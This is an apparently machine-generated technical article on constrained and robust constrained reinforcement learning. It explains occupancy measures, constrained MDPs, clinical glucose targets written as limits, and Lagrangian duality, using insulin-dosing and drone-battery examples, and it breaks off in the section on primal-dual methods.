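# Constrained and Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare and Drones

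## What is constrained reinforcement learning, and why do medicine and drones need it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps to maximize a numerical reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program must also keep one or more quantities, called costs, under fixed limits. Robust constrained reinforcement learning requires the program to meet those limits in every environment within a stated range, because the environment where a program works is rarely identical to the one where it learned. Papers on the subject often use medical treatment and drones as motivating examples, since a bad action in either can injure someone.

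### The basic terms

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the setting as a loop between an agent, the learner, and an environment, which the agent acts on. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *transition kernel*, written $P(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action. Such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

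Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step every five minutes, a reward a full day ahead counts for about 5.5 percent of an immediate one. Adding up the discounted rewards of one run gives the return, and averaging over all the runs that the policy and the kernel can produce gives the *expected return*:

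$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Putting a cost $c$ in place of the reward $r$ gives the expected cost, $J_c(\pi)$.

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and much of the theory rests on it. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

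The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows in a few lines how the two formulas connect. The expected reward at step $t$ is the probability of each state-action pair at that step, times the reward for that pair, summed over all pairs. Discount each step, add up the steps, multiply by $1-\gamma$, and collect everything that belongs to the same pair:

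$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, which means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results. Expected return is therefore the inner product of reward and occupancy measure, up to the constant factor $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return and the same expected cost.

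### The constrained problem

The standard source for the constrained version is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In a *constrained MDP* one objective remains the thing to maximise and the others become limits:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

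Each $c_i$ is a cost, a number assigned at each step for unsafe behaviour, and its limit $b_i$ is the highest expected total allowed. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*. Some papers instead set a minimum on a "utility", which is equivalent after a change of sign.

By the identity above, each limit can be written in terms of the occupancy measure as $\langle d^\pi, c_i\rangle \le (1-\gamma)\,b_i$, so the objective and the limits are all linear in $d^\pi$. The set of achievable occupancy measures is also convex, meaning that any blend of two achievable ones is itself achievable, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this property essential to the analysis. Each limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it while some individual runs go well over.

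### Two examples

A policy can recommend insulin doses to a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes no insulin of its own. The problem is sequential because every dose affects later glucose (*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). The state holds recent sensor readings, meals and the insulin still active in the body. The action is a dose, and the transition kernel describes how this person's body responds to it. Clinicians want glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), so the reward can be 1 for each step in that range. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat low glucose as more acutely dangerous than high glucose, with severe hypoglycaemia starting below 54. The cost can therefore be 1 for each step below 70, and the limit is the share of time there that patient and doctor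 will accept, say 2 percent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that share becomes $b = 0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$. Trial and error on the patient is unacceptable because the learner finds out that a dose is too large only by giving it, and the insulin can't then be removed. Kwon and colleagues rule out this kind of retraining in medical control on ethical grounds.

The second example is a drone that collects data from sensors on the ground and must get home before its battery is empty. Its state holds its position, its remaining charge and the data still to collect, and its actions are to fly in some direction or to hover. The reward is the data collected. The cost of a step is the charge it uses, and the limit is the charge in the battery at take-off, minus any reserve the operator wants. *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* (2026) uses a very simple battery model in which a move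 uses one unit and a step of hovering uses half a unit, so 60 units would allow 50 moves and 20 steps of hovering. Charge used late in the flight drains the battery as much as charge used early, so the costs are not discounted ($\gamma$ is 1) and the sum stops when the flight does. Learning by trial and error on a real drone means running the battery flat in mid-air. AAIB (2023), the UK's air accident investigators, describe a drone that was filming the Henley Royal Regatta in June 2022 when it gave a low-voltage warning at 50 metres, lost power on its way back and dropped almost in free fall onto a boat, where by luck it injured nobody.

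A drone can follow a route written in advance without any learning, but another AAIB investigation suggests why a fixed route can fail. In 2017 a survey drone at Hinkley Point was following pre-programmed waypoints when the wind changed. The drone overshot its turns, began its descent on schedule over a construction site and hit a crane. A learned policy can at least choose a different action when the state changes.

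The number of trials is another obstacle. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained each agent on a video-game navigation task for three million steps. Insulin dosing may need more or fewer steps, but at one step every five minutes, three million would take over 28 years with one patient. Designers therefore use simulators. For type 1 diabetes, they often use the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal testing of glucose controllers (*Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, 2025).

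### Why state a limit instead of a penalty?

None of this strictly requires a constraint. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, scoring each step as $r - w\,c$ with a hand-chosen weight $w$, and run any ordinary algorithm. Many published papers do something similar. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* gives +0.2 for a reading between 140 and 180 mg/dL and −1 for a reading below 70. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, on type 1 diabetes, gives −10 for anything outside 80 to 180. The patients differ, and the right target range may too, but no clinical fact determines whether a low reading should score −1 or −10.

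Such numbers also imply trade-offs that are easy to miss. In the cardiac-surgery scheme, leaving aside discounting and a separate penalty for large doses, five readings in the best band cancel out one reading of hypoglycaemia. A reading of 65 scores as badly as one of 225, although the low reading is more acutely dangerous. Similarly, for drones, *UAV Trajectory and Bandwidth Allocation for Efficient Data Collection* (2026) uses one penalty for returning too late and another for running out of battery before landing. Together the penalties require four hand-set numbers, none of which sets a limit on how often the drone may fail to return.

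Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it gets to guess penalty weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99 percent of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99 percent of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a fresh agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights gave feasible policies, and many of those did the main task well. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that was both feasible and good. With all three, none of the 343 did. A grid is a crude way to search, and the researchers grant that an expert would waste fewer runs.

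Sometimes the search cannot succeed, however fine the grid. Suppose the drone can end its round with a detour that earns one extra unit of reward and uses one extra unit of charge, and that the limit leaves room for 0.3 units on average. The best policy takes the detour with probability 0.3. With a penalty weight of $w$, the detour is worth $1-w$, so the best policy always takes it if $w$ is below 1 and never takes it if $w$ is above 1. If $w$ is exactly 1, every probability scores the same, so the penalised reward gives no reason to choose 0.3. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that the best feasible policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise, while a penalised problem always has a best policy that does not. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning as a whole, prove a similar result for a small one-variable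 problem, where every weight leads either to a broken limit or to needless caution.

A limit such as "below 70 mg/dL for at most 2 percent of the time" avoids the guess because it describes the outcome itself, in measurable units. A doctor can object to it before training starts, and anyone with the glucose record can check it afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues add that loosening a limit is a visible change to the problem, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. This argument about accountability seems to me the most relevant one for both medicine and aviation. Aviation rules are already written as limits. eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the US federal rules for drones under 55 pounds, sets a general ceiling of 400 feet and a top speed of 100 miles per hour, and requires the pilot to make sure before take-off that the drone has enough power for the intended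 flight.

Choosing a limit can still involve guesswork. If the cost is in an arbitrary unit, its limit is about as hard to interpret as a weight, and Roy and colleagues mention researchers who had to train an unconstrained policy first to learn what range of costs to expect. They suggest setting the cost to 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, as in the insulin example, so that the limit becomes a frequency. Many of the algorithms also still use weights, called Lagrange multipliers, but adjust them during training in response to the limit. Ramirez and colleagues' case for limits applies to requirements that nobody is willing to trade away, and they accept that a penalty may be better for a preference, such as a smoother flight.

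A policy that meets its limit under a simulator's transition kernel may violate it under a different one. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from the training model. Kwon and colleagues used eight safe-learning algorithms to train policies on one simulated patient per group, then tested them on simulated patients not used in training. For seven of the eight algorithms, time in the healthy glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points.

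## How is a safety requirement written as a utility function?

Before anyone can check whether a limit survives a change of patient or of weather, the limit needs an exact form, and the occupancy measure provides one. The identity between expected cost and occupancy, given earlier, turns a limit $J_c(\pi) \le b$ into a linear inequality:

$$\langle d^\pi, c\rangle \;\le\; \tau, \qquad \tau = (1-\gamma)\,b$$

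The designer fixes the costs in advance, so the left-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of $d^\pi$. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, $\tau$ is the largest share of time the policy may spend in unsafe states. Geometrically, each occupancy measure is a point in space, and each linear limit is a flat boundary through that space. A policy is feasible if its point lies on the permitted side of every boundary.

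Papers scale the occupancy measure differently, so a limit copied from one paper to another may need rescaling. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) makes the entries add up to 1, as above. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$, so its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The 2 percent limit in the earlier insulin example is 0.02 in the first convention and 2 in the second.

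A *general utility* is any function $F(d^\pi)$ of the occupancy measure, linear or not, that serves as an objective or a constraint. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case $F(d) = \langle d, r\rangle$. Ying and colleagues allow one general utility as the objective and another as the constraint. They also cite a result that, in some MDPs, no reward function has an expected return equivalent to a given general utility.

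### Folding the limits into one function

A single general utility can hold an entire constrained problem. Chen and colleagues write everything as a cost to minimise. Let $c_0$ be the performance cost, which for a reward $r$ is just $-r$, and let $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be the safety costs with limits $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$. Their function is

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} \langle d, c_0\rangle & \text{if } \langle d, c_i\rangle \le \tau_i \text{ for every } i \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

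The function $f$ equals the ordinary expected cost for a policy that meets every limit, and plus infinity for a policy that breaks any limit by any margin. If at least one policy meets every limit, minimising $f$ without constraints gives the same answer as the original constrained problem. Chen and colleagues devised the function for the robust case, where the worst environment in a range determines the score.

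The function is convex, which means that its value at a blend of two points never exceeds the same blend of its values at those points. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\big((1-\alpha)\,d_1 + \alpha\, d_2\big) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,f(d_1) + \alpha\, f(d_2)$$

Suppose both $d_1$ and $d_2$ meet every limit. The limits are linear, so each cost of the blend is a weighted average of the corresponding costs of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Both of those costs are at most $\tau_i$, so their average is too, and the blend is feasible. Since $f$ is linear among feasible points, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If $d_1$ or $d_2$ breaks a limit, the right-hand side is plus infinity, and the inequality holds whatever is on the left.

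The function $f$ is convex in the occupancy measure, but a learning algorithm changes that measure only indirectly, by adjusting the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their occupancy measures, so $f$ can still be non-convex in the policy.

The function $f$ is also not smooth. If the limit is 4 percent of time below 70 mg/dL, a policy at 3.99 percent might score −0.72, while a nearly identical policy at 4.01 percent scores plus infinity, and no slope describes that jump. Past the limit the function is flat at infinity, so policies at 4.01 percent and 40 percent get the same score, and a gradient algorithm has no slope to follow back to safety. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem for their gradient algorithm assumes that the gradients of $f$ are bounded and change gradually. The encoding satisfies neither condition, so the theorem does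 not cover it, even though the paper uses the encoding to bring constrained problems into its framework.

There is an equivalent way to write $f$ that is easier to work with:

$$f(d) = \sup_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m \ge 0}\; \Big[\langle d, c_0\rangle + \sum_{i=1}^m \mu_i\big(\langle d, c_i\rangle - \tau_i\big)\Big]$$

Here "sup" means the highest value that the expression can reach or approach over all choices of the nonnegative multipliers $\mu_i$. If every limit holds, each bracket in the sum is zero or negative, so the highest value comes from setting every multiplier to zero, which leaves the expected cost. If a limit fails, its bracket is positive, and raising its multiplier increases the total without bound. When the multipliers are held at any finite values, the expression is linear in $d$ and therefore smooth. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers use this by adjusting the multipliers step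 by step, so they never have to work with an infinite value.

### The glucose targets as inequalities

Diabetes clinics already use targets that fit this form. People with diabetes can wear a continuous glucose monitor, which takes a reading every few minutes, and doctors judge the record by the share of readings in each range. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) presents the targets of an international panel of clinicians, researchers and people with diabetes. For most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, the panel recommends more than 70 percent of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 4 percent below 70, and less than 1 percent below 54. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), part of its standards for 2025, recommends the same three figures for many adults.

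For older and high-risk people, the panel asks for only 50 percent in range but allows just 1 percent below 70, because low glucose is more dangerous for them. The Association's 2026 edition goes further, with an updated figure that adjusts the monitoring targets to a person's age, frailty and health, according to Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025). *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)*, a German-language guideline, keeps the goal of 70 percent in range for most people.

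To write the three main targets as inequalities, let $G(s)$ be the glucose reading in state $s$, and let $d^\pi(s) = \sum_a d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time the policy spends in that state, whatever the action:

$$\sum_{s:\,70 \le G(s) \le 180} d^\pi(s) \ge 0.70, \qquad \sum_{s:\,G(s)<70} d^\pi(s) \le 0.04, \qquad \sum_{s:\,G(s)<54} d^\pi(s) \le 0.01$$

The first target is a minimum share of 0.70 for time in the range. Since the shares of time inside and outside the range add up to 1, this is the same as a limit of 0.30 on time outside it. Each target then has a cost of 1 in the states that count toward its limit and 0 in all others. A reading of 50 has a cost of 1 under all three targets.

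Under a hypothetical policy, a patient spends 1.5 percent of the time below 54, 2 percent from 54 to 69, 74 percent from 70 to 180, 18 percent from 181 to 250, and 4.5 percent above 250.

| Target | Panel's figure as time per day | Limit on cost | Invented policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% between 70 and 180 | More than 16 h 48 min | 0.30 outside the range | 0.26 | Yes |
| Less than 4% below 70 | Less than 1 h | 0.04 | 0.035 | Yes |
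| Less than 1% below 54 | Less than 15 min | 0.01 | 0.015 | No |

The patient spends about 22 minutes a day below 54. This makes the policy infeasible, so the encoding gives it plus infinity despite its good time in range. Another policy with 71 percent in range, 3 percent below 70 and 0.9 percent below 54 gets a finite score and ranks higher. Clinicians would probably agree with that ranking, since Battelino and colleagues say the first priority is to reduce time below range to its target, before addressing time in range or above it. A constrained MDP can express the same priorities by using the low-glucose targets as limits and time in range as the objective.

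Small differences in wording change the cost. *Scale-up of the Diactive-1 mHealth program*, a trial protocol for children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes, applies the 4 percent target to readings between 54 and 70, while the panel applies it to all readings below 70. A patient with 3.5 percent of readings between 54 and 70 and 0.8 percent below 54 meets the protocol's target but misses the panel's, because 4.3 percent of the readings are below 70.

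A linear cost can also reflect severity. The same protocol uses a glycemic risk index, which multiplies the percentage of time below 54 by 3.0, the percentage from 54 to 70 by 2.4, the percentage above 250 by 1.6 and the percentage from 180 to 250 by 0.8, and adds the results. This sum is an inner product with the occupancy measure, and the invented policy scores 30.9. A limit on the index alone would not enforce the 1 percent target, because two very different patients can have the same score. Eliminating the time below 54 would lower the score by 4.5 points, but spending another 5.6 percent of the day between 180 and 250 would raise it by the same amount.

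All of these inequalities use a discounted share of time, while a clinic counts every reading equally. This difference can change whether a policy meets the limit. Suppose a patient is below 70 for the same hour every day. The true share is one twenty-fourth, or 4.2 percent, just over the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step every five minutes and a run that starts at midnight, the discounted share is 12 percent if the low hour is the first of the day and under 0.8 percent if it is the last. In the second case the policy satisfies the inequality even though it exceeds the clinical limit. The panel recommends judging patients on 14 days of data, but at this discount factor the second week has less than two billionths of the weight.

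A discount factor closer to 1 helps. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the two shares become 4.2 and 4.1 percent, and both correctly fail. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) states that $(1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)$ approaches the long-run average cost per step as $\gamma$ approaches 1, assuming that the system settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. The other remedy is to drop discounting and average over a fixed run of 14 days. The inequalities stay linear but use the undiscounted share of steps.

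### Requirements that a linear limit cannot express

Some safety requirements concern the whole pattern of behaviour, and no fixed cost per step can describe them. An appendix to Ying and colleagues' paper gives three such problems. The formulas below use the normalised occupancy measure and a limit $\tau$ on expected cost. Ying and colleagues set that limit to zero, which is equivalent after subtracting $\tau$ from every entry of the cost.

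The first is to imitate an expert without exceeding a cost limit:

$$\min_\pi\; D(d^\pi, d^E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle d^\pi, c\rangle \le \tau$$

Here $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, which a hospital might estimate from an experienced doctor's dosing records, and $D$ is some measure of distance. A linear reward isn't enough here. Suppose that in one kind of situation the doctor gives a small dose 60 percent of the time and a large dose 40 percent of the time. As with the penalty on the drone's detour, no fixed reward per dose can by itself make that mixture the only best choice, but a distance can.

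Ying and colleagues suggest either ordinary straight-line distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^E) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)}$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \| d^E)$ is infinite if the policy ever takes an action in a state where the expert never took it, so minimising it rules out unfamiliar actions. This is reassuring if the records are complete, but with only a few months of records it may also rule out sensible treatments that the doctor had no occasion to use. Barakat and colleagues combine imitation with reward by maximising $\langle d^\pi, r\rangle - w\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \| d^E)$, which adds another weight $w$ to choose by hand.

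The second problem is to explore as widely as possible under a cost limit, for instance when a drone has to survey unfamiliar ground:

$$\max_\pi\; -\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\log d^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle d^\pi, c\rangle \le \tau$$

The objective is the *entropy* of the state occupancy, which is highest when the policy spreads its time evenly. Suppose the drone can divide its time freely among four zones, one of them dangerously windy, and the limit allows 10 percent of the time there. The limit changes the best split from 25 percent in each zone to 10 percent in the windy zone and 30 percent in each of the others, which lowers the entropy from 1.39 to 1.31. A linear reward that valued the three calm zones equally would be the same whether the drone spread its time across them or spent it all in one.

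An algorithm can still treat entropy as a reward, but the reward has to change along with the policy. The slope of the entropy with respect to $d^\pi(s)$ is $-\log d^\pi(s) - 1$, which Ying and colleagues call a "shadow reward". For a zone that takes up 5 percent of the drone's time, this reward is 2.0 per unit of extra time, compared with only 0.39 for a zone that takes up 25 percent. To calculate it, an algorithm needs an estimate of its own occupancy measure, which an ordinary reward doesn't require. Barakat and colleagues say that simple counting, the usual way to make that estimate, becomes unworkable when there are very many states.

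Chen and colleagues also describe an entropy utility that rewards choosing actions at random within each state, rather than travel. A drone that moves randomly above one spot can score well on it without exploring.

The third problem is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the occupancy measure near a target set $C$:

$$\max_\pi\; \langle d^\pi, r\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dist}(d^\pi, C) \le \delta$$

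The distance to a set is the distance to its nearest point, and $\delta$ is the deviation the designer will tolerate. $C$ must be convex. It may be a single point, such as the occupancy measure of a policy known to be safe, so that the learner can improve on that policy while staying close to it. It may also be a region, such as all the glucose records that meet the three targets. If distance is the share of time that would have to move to another band, the invented policy is 0.005 from the region, because it would meet the targets if half a percent of its time moved out of the band below 54. It therefore passes if $\delta$ is 0.005 or more. A policy that meets both low-glucose targets but spends 69.5 percent of the time in range passes under the same condition. Such a distance does not show which target the patient missed, which seems a serious drawback in medicine.

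In principle, enough linear limits can approximate any convex requirement, just as a many-sided polygon approximates a circle. With thousands of states, this can require an impractical number of limits.

Other requirements are not even convex, and one of them is on the clinicians' own list. Battelino and colleagues set a target of 36 percent or less for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the glucose readings divided by their mean. In terms of the occupancy measure the target reads

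$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,G(s)^2 \;\le\; 1.1296\,\Big(\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,G(s)\Big)^2$$

where 1.1296 is $1 + 0.36^2$. One policy that holds glucose at exactly 80 and another that holds it at exactly 240 both have a coefficient of zero. Blend their occupancy measures equally and the mean is 160, the standard deviation is 80, and the coefficient is 50 percent. Two points that meet the target have a blend that fails it, which can't happen with a convex requirement. Barakat and colleagues say that many applications of interest are of this harder kind, and they prefer the name "general utilities" to "convex reinforcement learning" for that reason.

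### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" has at least three meanings in this literature, and sometimes a single paper uses two of them. Ying and colleagues use it for functions of the occupancy measure, but they also say the standard constrained MDP constrains "the expected total utility". In this second sense, the utility is a number $u(s,a)$ that the agent receives at each step, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

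The third meaning is a *utility of the return*, a function $U$ applied to the total of each run before averaging over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

Applying a function to an average can give a different result from averaging the function's values. Suppose a drone has 60 units of charge, and half its flights need 40 units while the other half need 70. Let $U$ be the shortfall, the number of units needed beyond 60. The average flight needs 55 units, so the shortfall of the average is zero. But the average shortfall is 5, and half the flights crash. Agarwal and colleagues apply their functions to averages, so the "zero-constraint violations" in their title refers to average costs. Their paper also states Jensen's inequality, which underlies the drone example: for a convex function, the function of the average is never more than the average of the function.

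Some differences between runs do not appear in the occupancy measure. Suppose a coin toss sets each patient's starting glucose at 80 or 240. One policy keeps it there, and another switches it between the two values at every step, which is physiologically impossible but illustrates the problem. Both policies spend half of their discounted time at 80 and half at 240, so any function of the state occupancy is equal for both. Yet under the first policy half the patients are never above 180, while under the second every patient is above it half the time. The coefficient of variation computed from the occupancy measure is 50 percent for both policies. Computed from one patient's record, it is 0 percent under the first policy and about 50 percent under the second.

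Barakat and colleagues mention work by Mutti and others that lies between the two approaches. It applies the function to the shares of time observed in a finite number of runs, instead of to the average over infinitely many. With a single run, this is close to what a clinic does with a 14-day record. An operator who needs every flight, or nearly every flight, to land with charge left also sets a requirement on individual runs, so they need a risk-sensitive limit instead of one on expected cost.

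## How is a constrained problem solved when the environment is fixed?

When the transition kernel is known and fixed, a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear programme whose variables are the entries of the occupancy measure. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem exactly. Learning algorithms are useful when the kernel is unknown or there are too many states to list.

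### A linear programme over occupancy measures

Not every set of shares that adds up to 1 is an occupancy measure. A drone can't spend all its time over a distant field, because it has to fly there first. The *flow equations* express this restriction. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in state $s$, then for every state

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, d(s',a')$$

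The left-hand side is the share of time spent in $s$. The right-hand side is the share from runs that start in $s$ plus the share from transitions into $s$ from any state, including $s$ itself.

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and every nonnegative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. To find the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

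The policy can take any action in states with a total of zero. Once the policy is fixed, the flow equations have only one solution, because $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy's occupancy measure and $d$ both solve these equations, so they are equal.

This is why the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex. A blend of two nonnegative solutions to linear equations is another nonnegative solution, so some policy achieves it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) describes the set as a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. In each state, the policy that achieves the blend weights each original policy by the time it spends there. Suppose one policy spends 40 percent of its time in a state and always gives a small insulin dose there, while another spends 10 percent of its time there and always gives a large dose. An equal blend spends 25 percent of its time in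 that state, 20 percent with the small dose and 5 percent with the large one, so the blended policy gives the small dose there with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5.

The constrained problem is then

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; \langle d, r\rangle \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \langle d, c_i\rangle \le \tau_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

With $m$ limits, some optimal policy randomises very little. This policy corresponds to a corner of the polytope cut by the limits, and a corner has at most one nonzero entry per flow equation and one per limit. Each visited state needs at least one nonzero entry, which leaves at most $m$ for extra actions. A drone with a single battery limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

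The programme grows quickly. Suppose an insulin controller distinguishes 40 glucose levels, 20 levels of active insulin, 10 meal sizes and 24 hours of the day. With 10 possible doses in each of these 192,000 states, the programme has 1.92 million unknowns. Solving it also requires the probability of every transition. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the programme to countably many states and approximates it with finite ones, but continuous readings from many sensors need a different approach.

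### Putting a price on the cost

The usual alternative is to charge for the cost instead of forbidding it. With one limit and a price $\mu \ge 0$, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(d,\mu) = \langle d, r\rangle - \mu\,\big(\langle d, c\rangle - \tau\big)$$

Let $D(\mu)$ be the highest value of $L$ over all policies for a fixed multiplier $\mu \ge 0$. When a policy stays within the limit, the constraint term adds zero or a positive amount to $L$, so $D(\mu)$ is never below the best feasible reward. The *dual problem* is to find the $\mu$ that minimizes $D(\mu)$, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible reward.

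A problem with one state shows how this works. A drone can fly fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 0.2 and no cost. The limit on average cost is 0.3. If $x$ is the share of fast steps, the reward is $0.2 + 0.8x$ and the cost is $x$, so the best feasible policy flies fast 30 percent of the time and earns 0.44. At a price $\mu$ the Lagrangian is

$$L = 0.2 + 0.3\,\mu + (0.8 - \mu)\,x$$

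| Price $\mu$ | Best response | Value $D(\mu)$ | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always fast | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Any mixture | 0.44 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.0 | Always slow | 0.50 | 0 |

The lowest value is 0.44, at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.8, so there is no duality gap. But the two actions score equally at that multiplier, as with the drone's detour earlier, so it gives the correct value but doesn't identify the safe policy.

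The gap closes in larger problems too, because of the convexity above. Let $p(\tau)$ be the best reward under the limit $\tau$, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be optimal under the limits $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Their blend meets the blended limit and earns the blended reward, and the best policy under that limit does at least as well. Therefore

$$p\big(\alpha \tau_1 + (1-\alpha)\tau_2\big) \;\ge\; \alpha\, p(\tau_1) + (1-\alpha)\, p(\tau_2)$$

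This makes $p$ concave, so some straight line touches its graph at $\tau$ and never passes below it. The line's slope, $\mu^*$, can't be negative because a looser limit never lowers the best reward. Any policy with cost $\tau'$ has a reward of at most $p(\tau') \le p(\tau) + \mu^*(\tau' - \tau)$. Subtracting the penalty $\mu^*(\tau' - \tau)$ leaves a penalized reward of at most $p(\tau)$. So $D(\mu^*)$ is no higher than the best feasible reward, and since it is never lower, the two are equal.

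The argument requires a line with a finite slope. *Slater's condition* guarantees one by requiring that some policy meet every limit by a margin, so that $\tau$ is not on the boundary of what is achievable. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition to prove strong duality for continuous states and actions with bounded rewards. A finite linear programme has no gap even without Slater's condition, and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman) gives conditions for a broader class of problems. All of these results assume a single transition kernel, and strong duality can fail once each policy faces its own worst environment.

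Slater's condition also limits how high the price can be. If a policy $\hat d$ stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$, its priced reward at $\mu^*$ is at least $\langle \hat d, r\rangle + \mu^*\xi$, and that can't exceed $p(\tau)$. Rearranging,

$$\mu^* \;\le\; \frac{p(\tau) - \langle \hat d, r\rangle}{\xi}$$

In the drone example, flying slowly leaves a margin of 0.3 and earns 0.2, so the bound is $0.24/0.3 = 0.8$, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most $1/\xi$, the form used in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). Suppose glucose may be low at most 4 percent of the time. If the safest policy achieves 2 percent, the multiplier is at most 50, but if it achieves only 3.9 percent, the multiplier could be as high as 1,000. Many algorithms search for the multiplier within such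 a range, so a small margin makes the search harder.

In practice, policies are usually neural networks, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities differ from the target policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state, the occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 per state can change the occupancy measure by up to 0.1, which is large when the limit is 4 percent of the time.

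### Primal-dual methods, CPO and CRPO

The *primal-dual method* learns the policy and the price together:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and its cost.
2. Improve the policy for the priced reward $r - \mu c$, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Raise the price if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, never going below zero: $\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\langle d^\pi, c\rangle - \tau)\big)$.

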